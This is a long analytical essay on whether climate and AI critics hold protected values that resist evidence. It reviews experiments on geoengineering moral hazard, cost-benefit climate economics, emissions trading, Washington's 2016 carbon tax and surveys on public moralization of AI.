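The choice resembles the one in Ritov and Baron's dam experiment, where people with protected values were more likely to keep the dam shut even though opening it would have saved more species. People who think that deliberately controlling the Earth violates it may likewise prefer unplanned warming to managed cooling. But participants in the experiment knew how many species would be lost under each choice. Opponents of solar geoengineering don't have that certainty, and may reasonably doubt the figures they are offered.

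HOME also maintains that geoengineering could be at least as dangerous as climate change. For anyone who believes this, the forecast and the sacred value are both reasons to oppose geoengineering, so their opposition doesn't show which one motivates them.

### Testing the moral hazard argument

Al Gore once feared that adaptation would weaken the effort to cut emissions, and many opponents of solar geoengineering make the same "moral hazard" argument against it. The term comes from insurance, where a homeowner insured against fire may take less care to prevent one.

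Research could still be worthwhile if it slightly reduced efforts to cut emissions. Suppose solar geoengineering would reduce peak warming by 0.5°C if it proved usable, but discussing it would delay emission cuts and add 0.1°C whether or not it proved usable. If p is the probability that it proves usable, the expected reduction in warming is 0.5p − 0.1, which is positive only if p is above 20%. Counting the damage from ocean acidification and the risk of termination shock would raise that threshold. These figures are invented, but they show why the size of the reduction in effort matters.

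Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, tried to measure this effect with about 340,000 American Facebook users. They ran advertisements for a large environmental organization in 2018 and 2019 and recorded how many people liked its page or signed up for its newsletter. Some advertisements mentioned only clean technology or cutting emissions, while others mentioned solar geoengineering or carbon removal.

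In the first experiment, calling solar geoengineering part of a "sensible" or "rational" climate policy did not significantly change the number of likes. A hostile message about "Big Oil's latest excuse" produced some differences among people interested in the environment, but Merk and Wagner attribute these mainly to reactions to the matching advertisement without geoengineering.

The newsletter experiment fits the paper's title less well. The table shows the percentage of people who signed up after seeing each message.

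| Message | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions only | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Solar geoengineering as a distraction from cuts | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% |
| Solar geoengineering as a substitute for cuts | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.65% |

Sign-ups among liberals fell by more than half when the message warned against being distracted by solar geoengineering. Messages about carbon removal also reduced sign-ups. The differences among liberals are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the differences among conservatives could easily be.

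This doesn't necessarily mean that liberals cared less about cutting emissions. The substitute message was an appeal to support work on solar geoengineering, so they may have ignored it because they disliked the idea. The distraction message was a better test because it was an appeal for help with reducing emissions, but it was longer and described a technology that most people had never heard of. A later campaign used almost the same messages to seek likes, and neither message about solar geoengineering significantly reduced the number of likes in any political group.

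Facebook's software also helped determine who saw which advertisement, so the groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't detect. Wagner used to help run Harvard's solar geoengineering research programme, which partly funded the study. Merk and Wagner say their results are not a good guide to what would happen if the technology became part of public debate.

*Moral hazards and solar radiation management* (Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo, 2024) describes a smaller but more carefully controlled experiment. Its 2,284 American participants, who did not know the study was about climate change, each read short texts on three topics. Depending on the group, one text was about solar geoengineering, ordinary ways of cutting emissions, or racism. Participants earned up to 30 pence by answering questions and could give it to a climate charity or one of two other charities. They could also click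 a link to a climate petition, and they reported whether they supported a carbon tax and intended to reduce their own emissions.

About 15.4% of those who read about solar geoengineering gave to the climate charity, compared with 14.8% of those who read about racism. None of the five measures differed significantly between the two groups. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo also tested how large an effect their data could rule out, and concluded that any change in the chance of donating was smaller than 5 percentage points. Their figures give a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4. A loss of up to a fifth of donors therefore remains possible, though the data give no particular reason to expect it.

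A third experiment, in April 2024, included 2,509 Americans. The researchers preregistered their analysis plan before collecting data. Participants read about solar geoengineering, about cutting emissions, about both or about neither, and then rated eight policies for reducing emissions. Reading about solar geoengineering had no significant effect on average support for these policies. People who read both messages supported the policies 0.05 standard deviations more than people who read neither, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

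Reading about solar geoengineering also made participants less confident that technology could solve global warming without large emission cuts, by 0.14 standard deviations. This is the opposite of what the moral hazard argument predicts. Perhaps learning that scientists are considering something so drastic makes the problem seem more serious. However, the text mentioned risks as well as benefits, and promotional material might leave out the risks.

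The comparison group matters in these studies. In an unplanned analysis, Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo found that people who had read about solar geoengineering were less inclined to reduce their own emissions than people who had read about ordinary ways of cutting them. The averages were 3.25 and 3.45 on a five-point scale. The researchers do not count this as moral hazard, because people who had read about racism scored about the same as the geoengineering group. But opponents often describe solar geoengineering as a distraction, and if a newspaper prints an article about it instead of one about cutting emissions, the relevant comparison is between those two articles. The same is true of the Facebook newsletter, where the alternative was a message about cutting emissions.

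### Governments and companies

Even a perfect null result among members of the public would not show that governments and companies, whose incentives are different, would keep cutting emissions. Suppose a government has promised to reach net zero by 2050 and finds that it will lose an election if it makes the next round of cuts. If spraying could hold temperatures down in the meantime, a minister might call 2060 a responsible target, even if no voter had become less concerned about the climate.

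Leaders may also act on mistaken ideas about the public. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo describe a climate game by Andrews and two other researchers in which participants playing policymakers expected some moral hazard from those playing citizens, who showed none. Merk and Wagner likewise suggest that moral hazard may depend more on vested interests and what policymakers think the public believes than on the public itself.

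Companies could replace emission cuts more directly by buying "cooling credits", which HOME warns about. These are sold as offsets for the buyer's emissions, and the money pays someone to release reflective particles. A company could buy them and burn as much fuel as before. Regulators would have to approve the credits before they counted towards a legal limit, so whether they delay cuts depends partly on rules that governments have yet to write.

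Following decisions over time would give better evidence. Researchers could check whether governments that fund solar geoengineering go on to adopt weaker emission targets than similar governments that don't, and whether oil companies cite it when they lobby against regulation. So far, there has been too little of this funding or lobbying to study. An activist who expects governments to use the technology as an excuse for weaker targets is therefore making a political judgement that the experiments mostly don't test. She would be closed to evidence if she still expected this after several governments had funded the research and cut emissions on schedule.

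### Would opponents object if it worked?

In *Ideological divides around solar radiation modification geoengineering*, Davies (2026), a law professor in Amsterdam, considers three possible reasons for wanting to stop research: fear about safety, moral hazard or governance; confidence that emissions will fall quickly; and concern about the kind of society that solar geoengineering might create or preserve. He finds the third most plausible. He thinks safety and governance don't explain opposition to research very well, because they are full of unknowns that only research can address. But someone who blames climate change on capitalism and endless growth has a reason to reject the technology "precisely if" it is workable and safe, because it would allow that system to continue.

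Davies, in *Could SRM's Greatest Risk Be That It Works?*, compares this position to burning one's ships so that nobody can turn back. If only a crisis will persuade people to change society, softening the crisis may do more harm than good. He considers the position coherent and does not accuse its holders of ignorance.

Some opponents' statements support him. HOME calls geoengineering "a calculated effort to uphold and perpetuate a failing economic system", and Larsson Blind said that the solution to the crisis is "a change in societal structures". Some of the climate campers objected to carbon capture on similar grounds. The egalitarians in Kahan and colleagues' experiment found a climate study less convincing after a story about geoengineering than after one about emission limits. They may also have been reacting to what the remedy implied about society.

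Bruggink and colleagues, who published three months before Davies, describe the opposition differently. In their summary for the Solar Geoengineering Non-Use Agreement, they insist that the opposition rests on "serious legal, political, ethical, and scientific concerns". Two of them, Aarti Gupta and Frank Biermann, are prominent advocates of non-use. The group was mainly rejecting the idea that opponents are uninformed or hostile to science, which Davies doesn't claim. They and Davies still disagree about which reasons matter most, and a list of stated reasons can't settle that, because a campaign will normally use every argument it has.

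Davies's reasoning has a gap, because uncertainty can be a good reason to oppose research that itself makes a dangerous outcome more likely. HOME argues that small experiments make the technology seem normal and lead to larger ones. Someone who thinks no government could be trusted to control the climate has little use for better data about aerosols, and may fear what others will do with it. Both concerns are predictions about politics, and a person could hold them without objecting to capitalism.

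Clark (2023), in *How to Argue about Solar Geoengineering*, also traces the dispute to expectations about politics. People who expect emissions to fall too slowly to prevent catastrophe can see research as a sensible way to reduce the damage, while those who think a fast and fair transition is still possible can object that it would divert time and money from safer solutions. On this account, evidence about how quickly countries are cutting emissions should influence both sides, but it would not influence everyone. Most of the local organizers whom de Moor interviewed about adaptation already doubted that anyone could prevent dangerous climate change, yet they kept campaigning for emission cuts.

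A survey could test Davies's explanation directly. Researchers would ask opponents to suppose that solar geoengineering is safe, that a fair treaty governs it and that emissions still fall on schedule. Those who would still reject it show consequence insensitivity, which means keeping a moral judgement even when assuming good results. Researchers could then ask this group whether they would accept it in an equal society that had given up economic growth. If Davies is right, many would, whereas people defending the Earth's integrity should still refuse. None of the studies described here included these questions.

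### Tampering with nature

Many people who are not activists also feel uneasy about solar geoengineering. Psychologists use the term "aversion to tampering with nature" for a general discomfort with altering natural processes. Unlike a protected value, this aversion comes in degrees, and someone who feels it strongly might still accept spraying particles into the stratosphere to prevent a famine.

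The complaint that scientists are "playing God" expresses a similar unease. *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument* divides it into three questions: whether people know enough to intervene, whether they can control what they start, and whether they would use that power benevolently. Research can help with the first two, and history with the third. Some people would still be uncomfortable after good answers to all three, and their objection is probably closer to a sacred value.

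*Public Perceptions and Support of Climate Intervention Technologies*, the largest survey of public attitudes, questioned 30,284 people in 30 countries. Each participant read about one of three groups of technologies. Methods that rely on ecosystems, such as planting trees, tended to receive the most support, followed by engineered carbon removal and then solar geoengineering. This fits the idea that people prefer remedies that seem natural, but trees are also familiar, and planting a forest is unlikely to alter the monsoon, so people may have been judging risk rather than naturalness.

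### Speaking for the Global South

Opponents often say that solar geoengineering would harm poor countries most. HOME expects the worst effects in the Global South and the Arctic, and says that promoting these technologies continues colonial practices. In the 30-country survey, however, people in the Global South were more supportive of every technology except planting forests than people in the Global North were. They were also more positive about the benefits, and the gap was widest for solar geoengineering.

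They had several reasons to be more interested. On average they were younger, more worried about climate change, and more likely to expect it to harm them and to have lived through a recent natural disaster. But they could be more supportive than Europeans without being in favour. Most people in all regions knew little about these technologies, and opinions formed after reading a short description may not last.

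People in the Global South were also aware of the dangers. People in the Global North worried more about side effects and harm to nature, while those in the Global South worried more that rich and poor countries would bear unequal risks and that solar geoengineering would undermine emission cuts. The last two concerns are among the campaigners' main arguments. Campaigners can therefore fairly say that they share many of the concerns of people in poorer countries, but not that those people reject the technology as firmly as campaigners do.

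The African ministers have a better claim to speak for their countries, since that is part of their job. But a government's position can differ from its citizens' opinions, and *What Would a Fair and Inclusive SRM Non-Use Process Look Like?* (Hassan, 2025) notes that civil society was largely absent from the ministers' discussions. Supporters of research have the same problem. A scientist in Massachusetts who says that poor countries need this option has no mandate from them, and people who respond favourably to a survey have not consented to an experiment.

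National surveys can also obscure the views of the people with the most at stake. A representative sample of 1,000 Swedes would include only a handful of Saami, and even if all of them opposed a test flight over Kiruna, the national average would hardly change.

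## The costs of cutting emissions

Most opponents of solar geoengineering want governments to cut emissions faster instead. That also costs money, and a campaigner who regards cutting emissions as an absolute duty may think it wrong even to ask how much. Economists who have estimated the cost have often favoured weaker targets than the climate movement wants.

### How economists weigh costs against damage

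Economists compare the cost of avoiding one more tonne of carbon dioxide with the damage that tonne would do. The first cuts, such as insulating draughty buildings, are cheap, and later ones, such as making steel without coal, cost more. Under a cost-benefit rule, governments should keep cutting until avoiding another tonne would cost as much as the damage from emitting it.

The best-known model of this kind is DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus began developing around 1990. *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) treats emission cuts as an investment: people consume less now so that others can consume more later. Consumption is defined broadly, to include health, environmental services and possibly the welfare of other species. The model can therefore include nature, but only by putting a price on it, which is what someone with a sacred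 value objects to.

Barrage and Nordhaus estimate that 3°C of warming would cost the world 3.12% of its output. Of this, 1.62 percentage points come from published studies, 1 point comes from a study of tipping points, and the remaining half a point is their own allowance for everything else. They call damage "the thorniest issue in climate-change economics" and acknowledge that most of the published studies leave out biodiversity loss, extreme events and social unrest.

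The results also depend on how much weight the model gives the future. It discounts future goods by an average of 3.9% a year this century, so $100 of damage in 80 years counts as about $5 today. At 2% a year, it would count as about $20. Part of the discount is there because future people are expected to be richer, but another part gives their well-being less weight just because they live later. Over 80 years, this second part alone cuts that weight by more than half. An activist can reject it without disputing any of Nordhaus's evidence, because it is a value judgment.

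### When a limit and a cost-benefit rule disagree

A simplified example shows how the two approaches can lead to different policies. Suppose the world will warm by 3°C without further cuts and by 1.5°C if it eliminates emissions, and that partial cuts reduce warming proportionally. Damage, using the DICE formula, is 0.3467% of output times the square of the warming. Eliminating emissions costs 4% of output, between DICE's figures of 11% for 2020 and 2.7% for 2100. As in DICE, partial cuts cost proportionally much less.

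| Emissions cut | Warming | Damage (% of output) | Cost of cuts (% of output) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0°C | 3.12 | 0.00 | 3.12 |
| 20% | 2.7°C | 2.53 | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| 40% | 2.4°C | 2.00 | 0.37 | 2.37 |
| 60% | 2.1°C | 1.53 | 1.06 | 2.59 |
| 80% | 1.8°C | 1.12 | 2.24 | 3.36 |
| 100% | 1.5°C | 0.78 | 4.00 | 4.78 |

A fixed limit of 1.5°C requires the world to eliminate its emissions. Under the cost-benefit rule, the world would cut them by about 40%, the level at which the combined cost of climate damage and emissions cuts is lowest. Raising the cut from 40% to 60% would avoid damage worth 0.47% of output but cost an extra 0.69% of output.

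The cost-benefit answer is sensitive to the assumed damages and costs. If warming did twice as much damage, the best choice in the table would be a 60% cut, and if cuts also cost half as much, it would be 80%. The two rules would agree if passing 1.5°C set off a further disaster costing more than 2.41% of output. Barrage and Nordhaus warn that their damage formula omits possible thresholds at 1.5°C or 2°C other than those in the tipping-point study. Whether the limit makes economic sense therefore depends partly on whether such thresholds exist, which is a question for climate scientists.

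Estimates from full models vary almost as much. The latest version of DICE puts the optimal level of warming by 2100 at 2.6°C, according to *Dynamic Financial Analysis (DFA) of General Insurers under Climate Change* (2025). *On the optimality of 2°C targets and a decomposition of uncertainty* found that the best level could be from 1.1°C to 3.5°C, depending on the discount rate and the cost of cutting emissions. The economist Joseph Stiglitz told The Intercept that Nordhaus's projections were "wildly wrong". So a campaigner who wants 1.5°C and a critic who would accept 3°C can each find a published estimate to support them, and each may be tempted to choose it for its conclusion.

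### Selling the right to pollute

Someone who insists on a fixed limit still has a reason to care about costs, because a government can meet the same limit at different costs. Economists can also fix the temperature in DICE and find the cheapest way to meet it, as *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* does.

The cheapest way to cut emissions is usually to put a price on pollution. Suppose a law requires two power stations to cut 100 tonnes each, and one can do it for $20 a tonne and the other for $100. The total cost is $12,000. If the second station can pay the first to cut the other 100 tonnes as well, and those also cost $20 a tonne to cut, the total falls to $4,000. Blinder (1987) used this kind of reasoning in *Hard Heads, Soft Hearts* to argue for pollution fees or for licences that companies can buy and sell.

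Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, argued against emissions trading in The New York Times in December 1997. At the Kyoto climate conference that month, the United States had insisted that countries should be able to trade emission rights. Sandel thought this would be like letting people pay to litter. Fines carry a moral judgment that fees lack, so selling permits could remove the stigma from polluting. He also worried that letting rich countries buy their way out of cutting their own emissions would weaken the sense of shared sacrifice that future agreements would need.

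Economists, some of them Sandel's colleagues, sent the newspaper scathing letters accusing him of misunderstanding markets. Their best argument is that carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. A tonne avoided in India helps the climate as much as one avoided in Ohio, whereas picking up a beer can in the Himalayas does nothing for the view in the Grand Canyon if someone has left a can there. A country that pays for cuts where they are cheaper can also make more of them for the same money.

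They had some evidence from an American programme that let power companies trade permits for sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. *An interim evaluation of sulfur dioxide emissions trading* (Schmalensee, Joskow and colleagues, 1998) found that the programme had more than met its early goals, on time and for less than projected. A December 1997 letter in The Christian Science Monitor claimed that the cuts were costing only 5% to 10% of the first projections. If that figure came from the price of permits, it was too low, because Schmalensee and colleagues found that permit prices substantially understated the cost of the cuts.

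The sulphur programme shows that companies can trade permits and still pollute less. But a legal cap forced them to cut pollution, so there is little evidence from it on whether trading changed anyone's attitude to pollution, which was Sandel's concern. He later accepted that emitting carbon dioxide is not wrong in itself, since everyone does it by breathing, but that emitting too much is. He says the economists' arguments were not the reason he changed this part of his public position. He still thinks that markets in pollution could encourage people to treat nature as a dumping ground for those who can afford it, but admits that such effects are hard to predict.

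### Washington's carbon tax

In November 2016, voters in Washington State rejected Initiative 732, which would have created the first carbon tax in the United States. It won about 42% of the vote in early counts. Several of the state's leading environmental groups had declined to support it.

Washington State's Initiative 732 would have taxed carbon dioxide at $15 per tonne from July 2017 and $25 a year later, then gradually raised the rate to at most $100, according to the Washington House Office of Program Research's *Summary of Initiative 732* (2016). The state would have given the money back by lowering the sales tax from 6.5% to 5.5%, almost abolishing a business tax on manufacturers and making payments to low-income working households. Yoram Bauman, the economist behind the plan, designed it to appeal to conservatives as well as liberals.

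Inside Climate News' *Washington State Voters Reject Nation's First Carbon Tax* reports that groups including the Sierra Club, the Union of Concerned Scientists and 350Seattle.org withheld support for the tax. Audubon, a bird conservation group, campaigned for it, and the climate scientist James Hansen called it imperfect but the best approach so far. Some Sierra Club members in Washington resigned over the club's decision not to support the tax.

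The Sierra Club (2016) gave two main reasons. Low-income people and communities of colour suffer most from pollution, but Bauman's campaign had not put them at the centre of its planning, and the initiative offered none of the investment they wanted in transit, housing and green jobs. The club also feared that the state would lose money it needed for schools and social services. State officials predicted a loss of about $200 million a year in the first four years, while the Sightline Institute, an environmental think tank, put it at nearly $80 million.

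Front and Centered, a coalition of 60 groups rooted in communities of colour, opposed the tax. Its coordinator, Aiko Schaefer, objected to giving the revenue away in tax breaks, some of them for corporations, and said the measure was "written on backs of poor people". The Nation's *The Carbon Tax on the Ballot in Washington State* warned that passing such a "right-wing friendly model" could set back the climate justice movement for a decade.

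The claim about poor people is partly empirical, and the evidence mostly contradicts it. A carbon tax alone would hit the poor hardest, but the Tax Policy Center pointed out that sales taxes do too, so using carbon tax revenue to cut sales taxes reduces the harm. An economist at Berkeley wrote in The Conversation that green spending, which the opponents preferred, tends to benefit richer households. He or she added that it was hard to imagine a better policy for the poor than a tax credit of up to $1,500.

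But Schaefer had a point about some families. Sightline estimated that the payments would miss about 340,000 low-income households. At $25 a tonne, a household that bought 500 gallons of gasoline a year would have paid about $125 more for it. The household would have needed to spend $12,500 on taxable goods to recover that from the sales tax cut, which a poor family might not do. The legislature would have had to wait two years to amend the initiative and fix this.

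The other objections were about values and political strategy. Someone can accept every estimate of the tax's effects and still think the people most harmed by pollution should help write the law. None of the main opponents seems to have rejected carbon pricing itself. Front and Centered's *Voters Reject I-732, 'Revenue-Neutral' Approach to a Carbon Tax* says the group supports pricing that makes polluters pay for investment, and in 2018 its steering committee urged members to back a carbon fee of that kind "without reservation". That support is hard to explain if the opponents regarded any price on pollution as a taboo trade-off.

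The environmental groups' political judgement is easier to criticize. Bauman predicted that they would come to see their opposition to his tax as a mistake, and voters also rejected the 2018 fee. But the groups' support might not have saved his tax. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2023) found that voters' ideology explained 90% of the variation between precincts in the two referendums, and that fear of higher energy bills partly explained average voters' opposition.

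Washington eventually got a carbon price through a law that makes large polluters buy permits. Pacific Environment's *Washington voters protect Climate Commitment Act* (2024) reports that at least 35% of the auction revenue must go to projects that benefit vulnerable and overburdened communities. In 2024 more than 575 organizations campaigned against repealing the law, and Axios' *Measure to repeal Washington's cap-and-trade system fails* (2024) reports that over 60% of voters opposed repeal. The opponents of the 2016 tax can cite this as evidence that investing the money wins support. But the permits have raised money only since 2023, so the state went more than five years without the price that Bauman's tax would have imposed. Nobody can know whether the later law would have passed if his tax had already been in place.

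### A target that became a cliff

In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments promised to keep warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate campaigner, credits these numbers with focusing attention and giving advocates a standard to hold governments to. A government can always claim to be balancing costs and benefits, but it is harder to claim that rising emissions are compatible with 1.5°C.

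The same campaigner thinks that many people came to see 1.5°C as a cliff edge. Scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures, with effects that would take anywhere from a decade to thousands of years to unfold. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost, and they hurriedly switched to the message that every fraction of a degree matters. Strictly, one hot year doesn't break the Paris goal, which refers to the long-term average, but that distinction is hard to convey in a slogan.

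Under the DICE formula, each further tenth of a degree of warming does more damage than the last. Warming from 1.5°C to 1.6°C adds damage worth about 0.11% of output, and warming from 2.5°C to 2.6°C adds about 0.18%. Preventing further warming therefore becomes more valuable after the world passes the target, whereas treating the target as a cliff suggests that the effort becomes pointless. People who gave up in 2024 would have done so while that value was rising.

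It is unknown how many activists believed there was a cliff at 1.5°C. The campaigner's account is one person's recollection, and none of the studies described here asked activists about the target before and after 2024. Many may have used 1.5°C as a slogan while knowing that damage rises gradually. The quick change of message fits that explanation, but it would also fit if activists had believed in the cliff and needed a new reason to continue.

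### Wind turbines and wild land

Environmentalists also disagree among themselves when a remedy for climate change damages nature. Wind turbines can kill birds and bats, and solar farms take up land. Someone who holds both the climate and wild places sacred then faces a tragic trade-off, and can't settle it by refusing to put a price on nature.

In *Nature conservation versus climate protection*, Blöbaum, Engel and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,427 Germans to look for a clash between these values. They asked how far people accepted wind turbines, solar panels in cities, solar farms in open country, and building with wood instead of cement. They also asked whether the key task of conservation is to protect the diversity of animals and plants or to preserve places for human recreation.

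People who stressed biodiversity were slightly more in favour of wind turbines and of solar farms in open country (a correlation of 0.17 for each). When the researchers accounted for people's other values, their political orientation and how strongly they felt obliged to protect the climate, the link with wind turbines disappeared but did not become negative. In the same analysis, people who stressed recreation were slightly less in favour of turbines. Blöbaum and colleagues conclude that the values behind conservation and climate protection do not fundamentally conflict.

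If they are right, most disputes over wind farms should be open to negotiation about where to put the turbines. But participants in the survey could easily avoid the conflict, because they rated turbines in general, which they mostly liked, and never had to choose between a wind farm and a particular forest. They were also ordinary members of the public. A local conservationist who has spent 20 years protecting a breeding site for eagles might answer the survey the same way and still oppose a turbine beside that site.

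Some people who cite wildlife against wind farms are mainly concerned about something else. Blöbaum and colleagues mention signs that some right-wing groups use conservation arguments to widen the divide. An activist who knows this may dismiss a sound study of bird deaths because of who is quoting it.

### What happens when people learn the cost

Only one of the experiments on climate policy described here recruited activists. *Channeling environmentalism into climate policy* (Soliev, Janssen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 119 participants at Fridays for Future demonstrations in Germany in late 2019. It tested "nudges", small changes in how a survey presents a policy. Activists who received nudges supported introducing a carbon tax more than those who did not, although the effects on more general outcomes varied. Those with moderate environmental commitment were the most likely to respond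 to the nudges.

This suggests that even people at a climate demonstration don't have fixed views on every policy. But splitting 119 participants in half would leave about 60 people in each group, so even a difference between 50% and 65% support for a tax could be due to chance. The finding about moderately committed activists is based on even fewer people. The most committed activists may have been rigid, or they may have already supported the tax, so their support couldn't increase much.

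A more attractive description of a carbon tax can nudge someone into supporting it without giving them any evidence about its effects. Being easily swayed by wording doesn't show that a person is open-minded.

Behringer (2025) comes closer to testing how people respond to cost evidence, but used a representative sample of Germans rather than activists. Some participants received a personal estimate of what carbon pricing cost them at the current price, and others at a higher future price. People tended to overestimate the current cost, and became more supportive of carbon pricing when they learned the real figure. Those shown the future cost had underestimated it, and became less supportive.

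No study described here gave climate activists evidence about the cost of cutting emissions and measured whether they changed their minds, so the claim that absolute values make them ignore such evidence is untested. A version of Behringer's experiment at a climate march could test it if researchers asked about costs to society as well as personal costs, since activists may be willing to pay a great deal themselves.

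### When the optimists were right

Ignoring an economist's estimate can turn out well if the estimate is wrong. In the 2000s, many energy forecasters expected the price of solar power to fall slowly, but it fell much faster. Errors in the yearly rate compound over time. A price that falls by 3% a year drops by about a quarter over ten years, while one that falls by 15% a year drops by 80%. Campaigners who insisted that renewable power would soon be affordable were sometimes closer to the truth than the forecasters.

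By 2022 the IPCC had reported that the falling cost of wind, solar power and storage had made cutting emissions more attractive, and that in some regions keeping polluting systems might cost more than replacing them. Euronews (2022) quoted one of the panel's co-chairs as saying that limiting warming to 2°C would leave the world economy only a few percentage points smaller in 2050, not counting the damage avoided. According to a passage quoted by RenewEconomy, most of the studies the IPCC assessed found that the benefits of that limit exceed its cost.

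The results of Nordhaus's own model have moved closer to the activists' position. Between 2016 and 2023, its estimate of damage almost doubled, its estimate of the cost of limiting warming to 2°C fell, and the recommended level of warming dropped significantly. The model may still overestimate the cost of future technology, since it assumes that the cost of replacing all fossil fuels will fall by only 1% a year until 2050. That figure covers the hardest emissions to eliminate, such as those from aircraft and cement works, so cheap solar panels don't prove it wrong.

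A correct forecast also does not show that the campaigners reasoned well. Some had studied how solar panel prices fall as factories produce more of them, while others would have predicted cheap solar power whatever the evidence. Their treatment of other technologies can help distinguish the two groups. An activist who treats the high cost of reactors as a decisive objection, but thinks it immoral to count the cost of closing a gas plant early, is using cost evidence only when it suits her.

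## Moral conviction and party division over AI

Psychologists have begun to study whether some people reject AI regardless of its benefits, much as they earlier studied moral objections to cutting down forests and building dams. So far they have mostly asked ordinary Americans about using AI, which is weak evidence about people who campaign to prevent an AI catastrophe.

Objecting to AI, fearing catastrophe from it and joining an advocacy group don't necessarily go together. An illustrator may refuse to use an image generator because she thinks the company trained it on stolen work, yet regard talk of extinction as marketing. A programmer may believe that AI could kill everyone and still use it all day. The founding director of PauseAI's Australian branch guessed that many of the people who join PauseAI care more about other grievances than about extinction.

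### Who objects to using AI

The fullest study of moral objections is *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 working paper by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues. They first searched 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 for moral language. Headlines about AI contained about as much of it as headlines about vaccines and genetically modified organisms, two technologies known for provoking moral opposition. According to another version of the paper's abstract, moral language surged after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E.

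But headlines show how journalists write, and a story about a company accused of wrongdoing will contain moral words even if nobody in it objects to AI itself. The surveys are better evidence of what people think. Representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% opposed AI outright.

Most of these opponents showed consequence insensitivity, saying their view would not change even if AI proved beneficial. Most also showed quantity insensitivity, as some people do about the extinction of species, and thought their judgement should apply to everyone everywhere, which the researchers call universalism.

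Most opponents of a use can still be a small part of the public. If more than half of opponents would not reconsider, that group makes up between 3% and 6% of the public for a use that 6% oppose, and between 22% and 44% for a use that 44% oppose. The pattern may also vary by use. In an early version of the study, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for art, companions and legal tools, but chatbots were the exception. Perhaps people who oppose chatbots worry more about wrong answers, which better software could fix.

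These are also answers to a hypothetical question. When Baron and Leshner challenged people's protected values about the environment, a third of the values gave way. The question was about benefits, which may not be what the person objects to. If the illustrator believes that a company stole artists' work, proof that its product is useful shouldn't change her mind, but she could be quite open to changing it if shown that the company had paid for the work.

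### One attitude or many

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues also tested whether people judge each use of AI separately. They used a statistical model to look for hidden factors that would explain why some answers go together. A single factor fitted best, so someone who objected strongly to AI art also tended to object to legal AI. The researchers conclude that people have a general moral sentiment about AI, rather than weighing the risks and benefits of each use.

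This seems at first to conflict with *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), in which 589 Americans each rated 12 items from a list of 100 ways to use or treat AI, from thanking an assistant to letting AI decide criminal sentences. Average ratings ran from highly unacceptable to fully acceptable, and differences between the uses accounted for about 37% of the variation in people's judgements. Five qualities predicted a use's average rating very accurately: how many people thought it risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to reduce accountability.

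Both findings can be true, because one is about differences between people and the other is about differences between uses of AI. A person with a strong general dislike of AI can still find a robot judge much worse than a robot proofreader.

It is less clear that the general attitude is moral, because a single factor shows only that the answers are correlated, not why. Someone who distrusts the companies that make AI, or thinks AI makes mistakes everywhere, would also give similar answers about art and law.

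The reasons people gave don't settle this. Opponents who moralized AI typically gave practical reasons. An earlier version of the paper concluded that moral intuition comes first and the reasoning follows. That may be right, but people explaining themselves to a stranger often choose reasons the stranger is likely to accept, whatever their own main reason is. Researchers would have to ask people beforehand how much each reason matters to them.

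Michael Inzlicht, one of the researchers, also has a strong opinion about AI. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), he calls AI a "normal technology" and complains that otherwise smart people "lose their minds" when someone praises it. This doesn't invalidate the data, but a reader who dislikes AI might reasonably want to see someone else's interpretation.

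### What people did months later

Survey answers have no direct consequences for respondents, so the researchers invited earlier participants back for a grading task in which they could use AI. The follow-ups took place 75 and 573 days after the surveys. People who had moralized AI more were more reluctant to use it, even when it would have benefited them. A one-standard-deviation increase in moralization was associated with 42% less use.

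That is a large difference. If the drop is proportional and someone with an average score would use AI on 10 pieces of work, someone one standard deviation above average would use it on about 6, and someone two standard deviations above on about 3.

The long delay makes it unlikely that people were just trying to match their earlier answers, but it doesn't show that moral conviction caused the refusal. People may disapprove of AI and avoid it because they have never learned to use it, and both the disapproval and the avoidance could last for 573 days. Eriksson and colleagues found that people with more experience of AI accept it more, but low acceptance could also cause the lack of experience, since people seldom practise with a tool they disapprove of.

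The task is good evidence that many of the objections are sincere, because objectors turned down a useful tool, much as a vegetarian might refuse a free steak she might enjoy. But this refusal doesn't show that they are closed-minded. To test whether they also reject evidence, researchers would have to present them with some and see how they respond.

### Refusing on principle

A defender of these people can reply that insensitivity to consequences need not be irrational, just as a refusal to torture need not be. Someone may apply old principles to AI and conclude that only a human being should send another to prison, or that it is dishonest to pass off a machine's condolences as one's own.

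Some people want a much wider refusal of AI. In *When is it wrong to use artificial intelligence?*, the columnist Ross Douthat describes how Pope Leo XIV's manifesto on AI disappointed sceptics of the technology. One of them, Greg Conti of Princeton University, asked why the pope had to declare an age of AI already instead of calling for resistance.

Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), in *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, accepts that refusing AI on principle could be reasonable. She asks whether the evidence on AI and on the psychology of moralization supports such a refusal in practice.

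Facts about AI matter because a moral principle usually applies to a case only if certain facts are true. "Don't use stolen work" rules out an image generator only if its makers stole the work. Someone can hold that principle absolutely and should still be open to evidence about the training data. How people form their moral views matters too. If someone came to see AI as wrong because all their friends did in the months after ChatGPT appeared, the strength of the feeling is a poor guide to whether it rests on a sound principle.

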